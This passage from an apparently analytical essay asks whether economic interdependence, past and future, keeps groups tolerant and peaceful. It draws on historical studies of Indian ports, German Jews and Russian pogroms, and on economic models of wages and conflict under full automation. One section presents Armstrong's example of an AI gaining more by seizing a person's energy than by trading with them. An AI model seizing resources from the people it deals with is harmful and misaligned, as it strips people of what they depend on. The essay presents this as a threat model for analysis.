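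Even a service that nobody can copy may not protect the people who provide it. If a few families control it, they can charge high prices, and in a bad year their neighbours may decide that robbing them is worth the loss of future trade. Jha thinks this happened to the Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa, whose networks relied on family and community ties and were closed to outsiders. But any Muslim, including a recent convert, could enter the pilgrimage trade, so Muslim merchants competed with one another. This gave Hindus better terms, and so a share of the gains, without anyone having to organise it.

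The Muslim cleric Zayn al-Din al-Malibari wrote in 1528 that the non-Muslim rulers of the Malabar ports respected Muslim customs because of the trade Muslims brought, although Muslims were less than a tenth of the population. In 1262 the authorities of the Hindu temple at Somnath granted land to a Muslim merchant from Hormuz, even though a Muslim army had sacked the temple in 1026 and chroniclers reported great hatred afterwards. It took strong commercial interest to bring the two sides together.

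By contrast, Ahmadabad was a rich inland capital where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the favour of the court. It is less than 140 miles from the old port of Surat and has a similar share of Muslims, about one in eight. In the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of violence in which more than 324 people died. Surat had some violence, but Jha describes it as less extensive and severe. Towns where the Mughal emperors had minted coins were also rich but gave the two communities reason to compete. In one of Jha's main comparisons, these towns had about twice as many riots as similar towns.

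### When Christians in Germany began to lend money

The closest precedent for a group losing its economic role comes from Germany. The medieval Church forbade Catholics to lend at interest, and it tolerated Jewish lending partly to keep Christians from committing that sin. City guilds also shut Jews out of many crafts. Moneylending and insurance make up 71 per cent of the occupations that a standard reference work records for German Jews between 1350 and 1519. Some Christians disguised the interest or ignored the ban, but moneylending was mainly a Jewish business.

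The Reformation, which began in 1517, changed this in part of the country. Protestant leaders were more accepting of interest, and Protestants became better educated, so more of them could become bankers. Catholic cities kept the ban. Since rulers mostly decided a territory's religion, neighbouring cities with similar histories could end up with different ones.

Becker and Pascali (2016), in *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, recorded whether each of 1,298 of these cities had killed or expelled Jews in each century between 1300 and 1700. They compared the change in Protestant cities with the change in Catholic ones, so that lasting differences between cities would not affect the result. After the Reformation, persecution became 5.2 percentage points more likely in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, a substantial change given that the average chance was 13 per cent per city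 per century. Persecution rates in the two groups had not been diverging in the two centuries before the Reformation.

Persecution of Jews was falling in Catholic cities throughout the period. In Protestant cities it rose in the sixteenth century, when Protestants were beginning to compete with Jewish lenders, and then fell too. Useful work had not kept German Jews safe before the Reformation. Losing their protected role as lenders raised the risk of violence, but most Protestant cities recorded no pogrom in any given century after the Reformation.

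Book titles give a more frequent measure of hostility. Becker and Pascali trained a program to recognise anti-Jewish titles and applied it to more than 88,000 books in German and Latin. After the Reformation, the share of such titles rose by about 0.3 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, when the average share was only 0.3 per cent. The share was generally higher in Protestant cities from the 1540s onwards, so attitudes had begun to diverge within a few decades of the change in religion.

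The increase in persecution was larger in cities that specialised in trade, where credit mattered most. It was more than twice as large under one definition of a trading city and more than six times as large under another. Late in life, Martin Luther published a pamphlet that called on rulers to burn synagogues and expel the Jews, which might have made his followers more hostile even without competition over lending. That alone would not easily explain the difference between cities, because Luther had followers in every kind of Protestant city. Becker and Pascali also find that cities where Jews had lent money before the Reformation largely account for the shift. They acknowledge that Luther complained about Jewish lending too, so his readers may have directed their anger at those cities in particular.

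The hostility lasted into the late nineteenth century. In Prussia in 1882, Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant areas than in Catholic ones, and in the 1890s Protestant areas gave more votes to anti-Semitic parties. Intolerance can evidently survive for centuries, as tolerance did in the Indian ports.

The German case differs from full automation in an important way, because Protestant bankers stood to gain customers if their Jewish rivals left. Jewish lenders became less necessary at the same time as they gained Christian competitors, and Becker and Pascali cannot separate the two changes. Under full automation, people who had lost their jobs to machines would not be taking customers from anyone. Their neighbours might still covet their land or resent the cost of supporting them, but the motive that Becker and Pascali describe would be weaker.

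### Pogroms against middlemen in the Russian Empire

In the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire where most of its Jews had to live, the law kept Jews out of farming in most areas. By 1897 they made up 11 per cent of the population but 92 per cent of grain traders and 37 per cent of moneylenders. Peasants needed both services and seldom provided them for themselves. This dependence did not reliably protect Jews. Pogroms occurred mainly where Jews dominated these occupations, although for much of the time Jews were not in special danger in those places.

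In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020) divided the Pale into 576 squares and recorded the pogroms in each square for every year from 1800 to 1927. The chance of a pogrom in a given square and year averaged 0.5 per cent. It rose when an economic shock, such as a failed harvest, coincided with political turmoil, such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the assassination of a tsar. During turmoil, a local crop failure added 2.9 percentage points to the risk and a sharp rise in grain prices added 3.8.

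When a local harvest failed during political turmoil and grain prices were high, the estimated chance of a pogrom was zero where there were no Jewish lenders and few Jewish grain traders, and 12.5 per cent where all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish. Jewish dominance of other trades had no such effect. Hunger by itself didn't either. The famine of 1891 was the largest in the Empire's history, but it struck in a politically stable year and did not set off pogroms.

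Grosfeld and her co-authors explain this through debt. In ordinary times, a lender would often postpone or even forgive the loan of a peasant who had lost his harvest, because he expected to do business with the same family for years. During a revolution, neither of them knew whether the peasant would still have a farm. The lender might need his money at once, when the peasant could not pay, and the peasant might turn to violence because he expected the lender to demand it.

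The districts where Jews became grain traders were not random, and Jews might have entered the trade where their neighbours were already more hostile. Grosfeld and colleagues checked for this using earlier violence and the places where anti-Semitic books had appeared, and also compared neighbouring squares with different shares of Jewish traders and lenders. Their results held up, and they conclude that the effect is causal. The other two studies go further to address this problem because they could use an outside influence on occupations, such as a harbour or the Reformation, while Grosfeld and colleagues had no equivalent.

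Jha's theory does not fully explain these pogroms. He thinks that trading minorities attract violence when they keep too much of the gains, but most Jews in the Pale were poor, and there is no evidence that Jewish grain traders and lenders were richer than other Jewish middlemen. More generally, being useful protects a group as long as both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. That expectation can disappear in a week, long before anyone has replaced the group's services.

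### Has trade kept states from fighting?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade makes war between states less likely. John Oneal and Bruce Russett argued in "The Classical Liberals Were Right" (1997) that trade reduces conflict. They found that between 1950 and 1985, pairs of states that traded more relative to the size of their economies had fewer militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force. Katherine Barbieri, however, had found in "Economic Interdependence" (1996) that between 1870 and 1938, pairs of states with extensive economic ties were more likely to have such disputes.

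Part of the disagreement is about how to measure dependence. Suppose a country's trade with its neighbour equals 1 per cent of its GDP but half of its total foreign trade. Oneal and Russett would count this as low dependence, because they divided trade between two countries by GDP, while Barbieri would count it as high, because she divided it by each country's total trade. Erik Gartzke and Quan Li argued in 2003 that this choice of measure explains much of the conflict between the findings. If so, Barbieri's result is less damaging to the liberal case than it first appears, because a country that trades very little would lose little if it lost its main partner.

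Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because countries that expect to fight have good reason to trade less. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004) tried to allow for this and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied that trade does reduce conflict once one accounts properly for the size of countries and the distance between them. Trade probably makes two countries somewhat less likely to fight, but the effect is not robust enough to justify how confidently some liberals have asserted it.

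*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) finds that trade with the rest of the world can make war between two countries more likely, which matters for full automation. In the paper's model, leaders are rational and war always destroys trade, but negotiations can still fail because one side has information that the other lacks. A dispute is less likely to become a war if the two countries trade a lot with each other, since both would lose that trade. But a country that also trades with many others can replace more of what it would lose, so it has less reason to compromise with any one of them. Martin and colleagues find both effects in military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. The effect of trade on the risk of conflict was surprisingly large for countries close to each other.

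Montesquieu argued that trading nations stay at peace because one needs to sell and the other to buy. This evidence suggests that the need restrains them only if it is for that particular partner. A country with a hundred possible suppliers does not need any one of them very much, and a country whose machines can make almost anything would need them even less. The point about machines is an extrapolation, because the countries in the study were replacing one foreign partner with another and could not do without foreign trade altogether. Still, the finding suggests that full automation could weaken the restraint between two states well before they stopped trading, as soon as each could manage without the other.

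### Would the old reasons for tolerance survive full automation?

AI threatens whatever protection people get from having skills that are hard to copy. Jha never thought this protection was very secure. He regarded trading networks as safer, because locals can eventually learn what a minority knows. One of his examples is Spain, whose rulers had long relied on educated Jews as administrators. As Jews converted to Christianity, some under force, the crown gained Christian officials with the same training. Jha thinks this helped bring about the expulsion of the remaining Jews at the end of the fifteenth century. That replacement took decades, but AI could make a skill common much faster. Once an AI system can do a job, its owner can run many copies of it, and an occupation that a community has practised for centuries could lose its value in a few years.

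Networks might last longer, because admission to them does not depend only on ability. A Hindu merchant could not have sold cloth in Mecca, however skilled he was. In Germany, a religious rule was mostly what kept Christians from lending money, and Jews kept that role where the rule survived. In some Indian ports, Hindus who sailed overseas could lose their place in their caste. Jha notes that people in Gujarat widely followed this rule only after Muslim dominance of shipping had begun to decline, and he suggests that it may have been a response to growing competition. If so, communities there stayed dependent on one another by agreeing not to do each other's jobs.

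Groups could try something similar under full automation by reserving certain work for people or for members of a particular faith. They would have to keep giving up the savings from using machines, and any group that broke the rule would gain an advantage. The Catholic Church kept its ban on interest until the eighteenth century and backed it with courts and the threat of excommunication, but people still evaded it.

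On Jha's account, the property that would replace wages as a source of income is a poor basis for peace. He argues that a minority may become a target if its usefulness to others depends on assets that people can take by force, such as land and machines. A mob could not join the Indian Ocean trading network by killing a merchant, but a group that seized a solar farm could use its electricity the next day if it could run the equipment. Under Jha's conditions, a propertied minority would therefore be at risk for a different reason from a minority with nothing to sell: other groups might do better by taking its assets than by trading for what they produce.

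His condition that groups share the gains would be easier to meet. Muslim merchants in the ports paid for water projects and sometimes even for Hindu temples. The Daudi Bohras, a community of Shia Muslims descended partly from Gujarati converts, pay for clinics that non-Bohras also use and help people of other faiths after disasters and riots. A landowner who has never worked could do the same. People with neither work nor property could not, and would have to rely on others being generous to them. (Jha has since run experiments on whether owning financial assets changes how people see a conflict.)

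The most hopeful result for liberals is that the ports were still much more peaceful than similar towns in the early twentieth century, although Muslims had lost control of the ocean trade by the early 1700s. The institutions that people built around the trade seem to have outlived it. But those institutions also helped people find new ways to be useful to each other, so the result does not quite mean that tolerance survived without economic interdependence. After the shipping declined, workers in Gujarat's old ports specialised in crafts such as making silver thread and cutting diamonds, and apprenticeships often kept a craft within one community. In a 2005 national survey, Muslims were about 18 per cent of the urban population in districts headed by a medieval port but nearly 40 per cent of the small traders.

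The Bohras organised this more deliberately than most. Their religious leader has long advised members on what work to do, and many Bohras went into trades that caste Hindus customarily avoided. Jha quotes an anthropologist's interview with a man whose brother ran a struggling hardware shop in Mombasa and wanted to sell food instead. The brother wrote asking permission, was told to stay in hardware, and obeyed. Under full automation he would have no other trade to move into, and the leader's career advice would not help the community stay useful to its neighbours.

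Other legacies of the trade have less to do with jobs. In the 2005 survey, Muslims in the old port districts were about 7 percentage points less likely than Muslims in other towns to say that their neighbourhood had a lot of conflict. They were also more likely to belong to religious and social organisations and, unlike Muslims elsewhere, were about as wealthy as their non-Muslim neighbours. Some Muslims in other towns refused polio vaccination for their children because of rumours that it was a plot to sterilise Muslim boys, but Muslims in the port districts accepted it about as often as non-Muslims did. Trust of this kind could in principle continue among people who had no work. We can't tell from Jha's data how long it would last, since nearly everyone he studied lived in a town where people still worked for and bought from each other.

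Jha's count of riots begins in 1850, roughly 150 years after Muslims lost their dominance at sea, so it doesn't show how peaceful the ports were in between. Violence may have risen when the trade collapsed and then died down. In Germany, where Becker and Pascali could follow the change as it happened, hostility grew within the same century. By 1995 most of the ports had had at least one riot, although their first usually came later than in other towns.

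Becker and Pascali's account of Jewish history in Germany also suggests that the kind of protection matters. Jews had been important lenders there for about three centuries before the Reformation, but they depended heavily on rulers, whom they paid special taxes for protection. A ruler could occasionally let a mob attack them, then charge more for protection. In the Indian ports, merchant guilds and organisations with both Hindu and Muslim members could arrange boycotts and joint petitions when a powerful person threatened one community. Many Hindus had an interest in maintaining those organisations, so the safety of Muslims did not depend on a single patron.

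Party competition, along with local institutions, also helped keep the peace in India. Towns had fewer riots when several parties competed for power in their state, which fits the political scientist Steven Wilkinson's argument that politicians protect a minority when they may need its votes to win. The old ports' advantage was greatest shortly before elections in states with little party competition, where politicians had less reason to protect Muslims. People who lose their jobs to machines can still vote, so this protection does not depend on work, as long as those who control the machines still have to win elections.

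## Would groups still gain from trade if AI could make everything?

In the medieval ports of India, Hindus and Muslims each supplied something that the other could not easily get elsewhere. Under full automation, people who own nothing would have only their labour to offer, and machines would undercut it. Groups that own AI systems, land and energy could still trade what their machines make. Writers on comparative advantage often fail to distinguish these two cases, so an argument that some trade would continue seems to show that everyone could earn enough from it to live on.

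### Would work pay enough to live on?

Noah Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people, but thinks most people could still have well-paid work. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could produce either $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour's appointment or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 worth of care in the hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human.

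This works because computing power limits what AI can do but not what people can do. Smith's example also sets a maximum for the doctor's pay. Replacing her for an hour would take a fifth of the computing power in the example. That fifth could instead do $400 of engineering, so no one has a reason to pay her more than $400. If all of the computing power were worth only $20 in its best use, the maximum would be $4. Smith does not expect the price of computing power to collapse, because a richer society would find more things for AI to do.

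Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less optimistic. In his model, AI can in principle do all work, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. The value of an extra unit of computing power settles at a constant level above zero, and wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. People might keep jobs in hospitality or live music, but their pay would stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. In a second version, where AI also does research, the equations imply that better technology would keep raising wages, though far more slowly than total output.

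Restrepo explains why machines would take part in all essential work, rather than leaving some of it entirely to people as comparative advantage might suggest. If only people grew food, for example, its supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, and the shortage would hold the economy back. Machines would therefore grow food too. People would be like a tiny country trading with a huge one that makes both goods and whose costs determine the prices at which the tiny country can sell.

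How soon this would matter depends on how scarce computing power is. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could together perform about 10^21 operations a second, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. If AI needed as much computation as a brain does, those computers could have replaced between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Smith's limit could therefore protect many workers for a while after the software exists. In the long run, Restrepo notes, computing capacity could reach 10^54 operations a second, and humanity's combined brainpower would be negligible in comparison.

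Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. If that were more than they earned outside, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its workers efficiently. So they must earn at least as much outside. The argument applies only to total wages, so workers with particular skills could still see their wages fall sharply. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers in the zone needed farmland, they would have to outbid the automated economy for it.

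### When wages would collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and assume that machines take over those needing the least computation first. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is of little use without the others. Workers earn more than equally productive machines as long as there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each task that only people can do. With ten machines for every worker, for example, this holds until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks. But wages can fall suddenly before that point. In one illustration with that ratio, they rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent.

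If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually do all of it, and wages fall to the return on an equally productive machine, however much people save and invest. If some harder task always remains, wages can rise indefinitely, as long as investment keeps up with automation. With the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow fastest when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9 per cent a year, and collapse if it shrinks by more than 18 per cent. In their business-as-usual scenario, the share shrinks by 1 per cent a year and wages grow by about 2 per cent.

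In this model, a collapse leaves the wage about 64 per cent below its starting level, rather than at zero, given the same parameter values and no other improvement in technology. At today's prices, many people in rich countries could survive on a third of their pay, but most people in poor countries could not. The model has no separate price for food or housing, so it cannot show whether people could live on the wage.

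Korinek and Suh then add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Wages eventually fall to the machines' level, even if some tasks always need people, because the fixed input holds back investment. But if AI speeds up research, better technology can make wages recover after a collapse. They do not combine the two effects in one model, so they do not show which would be stronger.

A society could also keep some jobs for people even after machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give examples such as priests and judges. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing. Society would give up little output at first, but in a simulation where a government holds back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, it eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

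### Competing with machines for land and energy

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks that shortages of land and energy will eventually outweigh improvements in technology, because technology cannot improve for ever. Suppose landowners receive 10 per cent of all income, and AI multiplies both the labour force and the stock of machines by a thousand. In the standard production function that Barnett uses, wages then halve if technology stays the same, while the rent on each acre rises about 500-fold. Technology would have to become twice as productive to keep wages where they were. Wages would fall even further relative to the price of food, which takes a lot of land to produce.

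When only people worked, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved, labour became scarcer, and wages rose again. With AI, wages can stay below subsistence, because machines can keep working for less than it costs to feed a person. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He does not predict mass starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

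Restrepo points out that the total of wages and rents would still rise, even if wages alone fell. Higher rents would benefit a family that owns a farm, but a family that rents a flat would have to pay them out of lower wages.

Smith agrees that comparative advantage reliably protects people only if AI runs short of something that people do not need themselves. People can live without computing power, but not without energy or land. He cites famine in late nineteenth-century India, which growing cash crops may have made worse. The land was productive, but distant buyers could pay more to use it than local people could. Smith would therefore limit how much land and energy data centres can take. He says his argument shows that good jobs are possible, not certain.

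### The cost of hiring people

A person may be willing to work for very little and still not find an employer. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud compares adults under full automation to 12-year-olds today, whom firms would not want to hire even for a dollar an hour. Someone has to explain the work, check it and fix the mistakes. If that costs more than the work is worth, the firm loses money even if the worker is unpaid.

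*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows how an employer might rationally replace people with AI even in the part of a job where people have the comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system drafts all of a contract except one clause, which a lawyer can write more cheaply. She has to read the draft first, and the AI has to fit her clause into the rest, so letting the AI write the whole contract may be cheaper. The paper proves that, depending on the costs of the neighbouring steps, this can happen however large the person's advantage at one step is. It does not show how often it would happen.

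Goldstein and Salib expect AI to reduce some of these costs by making it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts. That would help people whose good work is hard for strangers to verify, but it would do little about the delay when an AI has to wait an hour for something it could do itself in a second.

### Are people like horses?

Pessimists often compare workers to horses, which also had a comparative advantage but still lost their work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* defends the comparison. Horses still had plenty to do after canals and railways were built, but the internal combustion engine eventually replaced them in almost every productive role. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. The long history of machines creating work therefore does not guarantee that a more general machine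 will also create it.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that horses never traded with anyone. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit of cloth and one of wine, and Portugal needs 170. Both gain by specialising, and either can refuse a bad price and make both goods itself. Horses could not refuse their owners' terms, but people can, at least while stronger groups respect their right to refuse.

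But refusing a deal is useful only to someone who can manage without it, so under full automation the right to be left alone would be worth most to people who already had property. A farmer with her own field could turn down a bad offer from the owners of AI and live much as before. A tenant with no savings could not, because even living without AI would require land that belongs to somebody else.

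Another reason horses lost out, according to Smith, is that stables took up city land and caring for horses took up people's time. Both became too valuable to spend on horses once there were cars. This explanation supports the comparison on land, though horses, unlike people, couldn't vote for laws to protect their pasture.

A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that the optimists' case depends on doubting that AI will become capable and cheap enough, and that comparative advantage adds nothing to it. This is mostly right about wages, because comparative advantage determines who should do which job but not how much the job pays.

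### Trade between groups that own AI

Two groups that each own AI and resources can gain from trade even if neither employs anyone. Suppose one unit of resources (a fixed bundle of land, energy and materials) yields the following:

| | Food | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 10 |
| Group B | 4 | 8 |

Group A is better at making both food and machines. But A gives up one unit of food for each machine it makes, while B gives up only half a unit. Any price between those two figures leaves both better off. At 0.75 food per machine, A can buy eight machines from B for 6 food instead of giving up 8 food to make them itself. B makes the eight machines with one unit of resources, which could have grown only 4 food, so each group gains 2 food from the trade.

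Now suppose B copies A's AI, so that a unit of its resources also yields 10 food or 10 machines. Both groups now give up one unit of food to make a machine, so no rate of exchange would leave both better off, and this source of gain disappears. B is still better off, because the unit of resources that earned it 6 food through trade now yields 10. A loses the 2 food it used to gain from trade. The spread of technology can therefore make a poor group richer while giving its neighbour less reason to value that group.

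The gain disappears because the two groups now give up the same amount of food to make a machine. If the copied AI had instead doubled B's output, to 8 food or 16 machines, B would still give up half a unit of food for each machine, and trade would be as worthwhile as before. Better AI ends comparative advantage only if it leaves both groups giving up the same amount of one good to make another.

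A might keep its AI secret and sell access to it instead. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models AI in a developing economy this way, as something firms buy from abroad each period. AI is then one of the goods groups trade. B would have to pay for it with something A could not make as cheaply itself, and A could threaten to cut off the supply. B would therefore have good reason to copy the technology as soon as it could.

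### What copying would leave

Groups could still gain from trade because they would have different natural resources, such as deserts and copper mines, which can't be copied the way an AI system can. Solar panels produce more in sunny places, and groups on opposite sides of the world could sell each other electricity or computing power when it is night for one of them. These gains could last as long as the geographic differences do. But they depend on owning the resources, so a group with poor land and no minerals would have little to sell, however good its AI.

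Groups would also have reason to trade because some factories are so expensive that it would be wasteful for every group to build one. Smith cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a computer chip factory doubles every four years. Two groups with identical AI could still save money by sharing one. Small groups would gain most, because a large group might keep a factory busy by itself. AI might learn to build efficient small factories, which would weaken this reason to trade.

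Groups can save on research by dividing it between them, even if they are alike in every way. If two groups want the same hundred medicines, each can develop fifty and share the results. Goldstein and Salib emphasise that using a discovery does not use it up, and that the cost per person falls as more people share it. This kind of trade suits groups that want different things unusually well, since both may need better batteries for different purposes. But a group can easily cheat by letting others do the research and copying the results, and no group will want to share discoveries that would help a rival build weapons.

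Some goods are valued for who made them or where they came from. A pilgrim wants a relic from the shrine itself. Restrepo doubts that the human touch will protect much work, because enough computing power might make up for its absence. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI matched the best in the world. His argument is reasonable for therapy, where patients mainly want to get better, but less persuasive for relics, because no amount of computing power can make a copy come from the shrine. Goods like relics would give a group something to sell, but only if other groups wanted them.

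### How much is variety worth?

Groups can also gain from trade because people like variety. Economists have a standard measure of this gain for two equal traders who each make one distinct good. It depends on *s*, a number for how easily one good replaces the other, which is high for two brands of salt and lower for wine and cheese.

Suppose each trader makes one unit of its own good and the two swap half of what they make. If x and y are the amounts of the two goods that a trader consumes, its consumption is worth

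(x^((s−1)/s) + y^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1)).

Without trade, x is 1 and y is 0, so the value is 1. With trade, x and y are each one half, and the value is 2^(1/(s−1)). The formula holds when s is greater than 1, which means people can manage with only one of the goods.

| s | Value of consumption with trade (without trade = 1) | Loss if trade stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.19 | 16% |
| 20 | 1.04 | 4% |

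Variety could therefore give groups a strong reason to stay on good terms or hardly any reason at all. If s is 20, a group that quarrelled with its only trading partner could make up the loss by producing 4 per cent more. A group that only wanted as many resources as possible would put no value on variety.

The number of traders also matters. With 100 equal traders and s at 5, trade makes each one's consumption worth about 3.2 times what it would be without trade, but losing one partner reduces that by only about a quarter of 1 per cent. Martin and colleagues' work on trade and war similarly found that countries with many trading partners have less reason to compromise with any one of them. Many automated groups could therefore gain a great deal from trade while each had little to lose by falling out with a particular neighbour.

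### Would groups' products become more alike?

Nobody knows yet whether AI will make groups' products more alike or more specialised. They could become more alike because designs and software are easy to copy. If every group can run the same AI systems, each can make a passable version of whatever the others sell, and s rises. Groups that fear depending on their rivals may also choose to make everything themselves.

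Groups might specialise more if AI lowers the cost of making small batches. A factory run by AI might profitably make medicines for a rare disease or clothes for one religious community, whereas a factory today needs a mass market. If AI also makes contracts easier to enforce, relying on a distant specialist becomes less risky. Groups with different values might also develop very different music, food and buildings, but this would not help trade if they disliked one another's products. For example, a community that bans alcohol would not buy its neighbour's wine.

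Whether groups would still gain from trade may depend partly on whether they already trade. In the theoretical model of *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026), countries that cannot trade make whatever their own consumers want, and so become similar and self-sufficient. Connected countries specialise and consume more in total. If this is right, groups that trade would have more and more reason to continue, while groups that stopped would learn to make what they used to buy and have less reason to start again.

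Economists could look for early signs in how buyers respond to prices. If a small rise in the price of one country's AI-designed goods sends more customers to another country's than it used to, those goods are becoming easier to replace. Economists would need to measure this separately for each type of good, because AI might make two countries' software almost identical long before it did the same for their wine.

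## When would seizing resources pay better than trading?

Two groups that each own AI and land could gain from trade under full automation, but one might gain more by seizing what the other owns. Rich countries today have little reason to do this. The United States could probably defeat Mexico's army, but buying Mexican cars costs less than conquering the people who make them. Much of what Mexico has to offer comes from its people's work, and an occupier would struggle to make them work well. A war would also kill some of them and end a valuable trade.

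Pessimists argue that full automation would reverse this, because a conqueror could use captured land, minerals, energy and machines without help from their previous owners. It could install its own AI there and keep making whatever the loser used to sell. Labour receives a little over half of world income today, so a conqueror who captured every asset but no workers would miss out on at least half of the loser's income, and probably more, because most machines still need people to run them. Under full automation, the conqueror could capture almost all of that income without the workers.

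An AI can benefit from trade through comparative advantage and still gain more by seizing resources, as Stuart Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows with an example about hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 instead of 20. But the AI could make 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one, so it would gain far more by taking that energy than by trading.

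Armstrong supposes that the person makes a hundred videos a day and that the world lasts only one day. He thinks the AI would then try to seize the energy even with one chance in fifty thousand of succeeding. That figure is too low if a failed attempt ends the trade. A day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while the person's energy would make 50,000, so the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than one chance in a thousand of succeeding. That is still a very small chance, and a group with much better AI than its neighbour would be in a similar position. Even if two groups had equally good AI, capturing the other's resources would double what a group has, while trade might add a fifth.

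Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage gives the weaker side no security unless something else already protects its property. His example leaves out the losses from fighting, which might deter the stronger side from seizing that property.

### Arming, then settling or fighting

In *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) compare that cost with the cost of staying at peace. In their model, two countries dispute a resource such as land, water or oil. They had ordinary countries in mind, but the model fits full automation unusually well because all income in it comes from the resource and none from labour.

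Each country starts with part of the resource and decides how much of it to turn into arms. Whatever the two countries have left goes into a common pool. If both agree to settle, they divide the pool in proportion to their arms, use their shares to make different goods, and trade. If either refuses, they fight, and each country's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. The winner takes whatever the war leaves of the pool, and the two countries no longer trade.

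The game lasts two periods, and a settlement covers only one. Countries that settle in the first period have to arm and bargain again in the second, whereas a country that wins a war in the first has no rival left and can disarm. War is therefore a way to escape the cost of an armed peace, a settlement in which no one fights but each side pays for weapons that determine its share. Both countries know all of this, and both might do better by dividing the resource permanently and scrapping their weapons, but neither can commit to leaving the other alone.

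Peace is stable in the model if both countries prefer it to war and neither could gain by preparing a surprise attack. If war is destructive enough, this holds however little they gain from trade. Let δ be the weight that the countries give to the second period, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the first). Peace is then stable for any division of the resource if the share that survives a war is no more than

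1 / (2 − √(1/(1+δ)))².

When both periods count equally, war becomes the worse option if it destroys at least about 40 per cent of the resource. When the second period counts half as much as the first, the threshold falls to about 29 per cent. Both figures assume that the damage lasts into the second period.

Caring more about the future makes peace harder to keep, which is a concern for groups whose leaders plan for centuries. People often assume the opposite, because someone who cheats a trading partner loses that partner's future business. But a country that eliminates its rival never has to arm against it again, and the more the country values the future, the more it values that benefit. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite experiments by McBride and Skaperdas (2014) that support this prediction.

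Trade helps most when the two countries' goods are very different, meaning that *s* in the previous section's formula is low. If war destroys nothing and both periods count equally, peace is stable for every division of the resource only when *s* is below about 2.6. At that level, trade raises what two equal countries can consume by a little over half. When *s* is 2 or less, trade at least doubles it, and equal countries might not arm at all, because a country that seized the whole resource would lose a trading partner worth more to it than the extra resource.

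Countries also need fewer arms to keep the peace when their goods are distinct. In the model, equal countries spend half of their resources on arms if their goods are identical, and a third if *s* is 2. Military spending today is a little over 2 per cent of world output, far below either figure, so the model is more useful for identifying which conditions favour peace than for predicting military spending.

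### Why equals can find peace harder

In the model, when war is not very destructive and the countries' goods are fairly similar, an armed peace is stable only if one country has much more of the resource than the other. This may be surprising, since one might expect a strong country to attack a weak one sooner than its equal.

Suppose two equal countries make identical goods, war destroys nothing, and the two periods count equally. In the model, each country under an armed peace spends half of its resource on arms and consumes the rest. A country that expected its rival to do this could put 91 per cent into arms, attack, and win with a probability of about 65 per cent. It would then consume, on average, the equivalent of 84 per cent of its own resource per period, compared with 50 per cent under peace. But its rival can make the same calculation, and if both prepare for war, they spend all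 of the first period's resources on arms and end up no better off on average than under peace, or worse off if their goods differ even slightly.

A much smaller country cannot afford enough arms to have a good chance of winning. The larger one therefore needs few arms to keep a large share, and would save little by eliminating its neighbour. It also gains something from buying the neighbour's goods. Near-equals arm heavily against each other, so each would save more by eliminating the other.

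Countries whose goods are distinct enough for them to live without arms can do so only if they are fairly equal, so this is not a general case for inequality. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2022) point out in *Trade, Insecurity, and the Costs of Conflict* that France and Germany, which fought two terrible wars in the last century, now spend virtually nothing on guarding against each other. The model is also no reason for people without property to feel secure. The small country survives partly by putting everything it has into arms and bargaining from there, and partly because its neighbour wants its goods. People who own nothing would have nothing to put into arms and no goods to offer.

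Differences in technology make peace less stable, because a country that becomes better at turning the resource into goods gains more from a successful attack than from a settlement. Armstrong's objection therefore still applies after accounting for the costs of arming and fighting, though those costs can still exceed the gain from attacking.

### A two-period example

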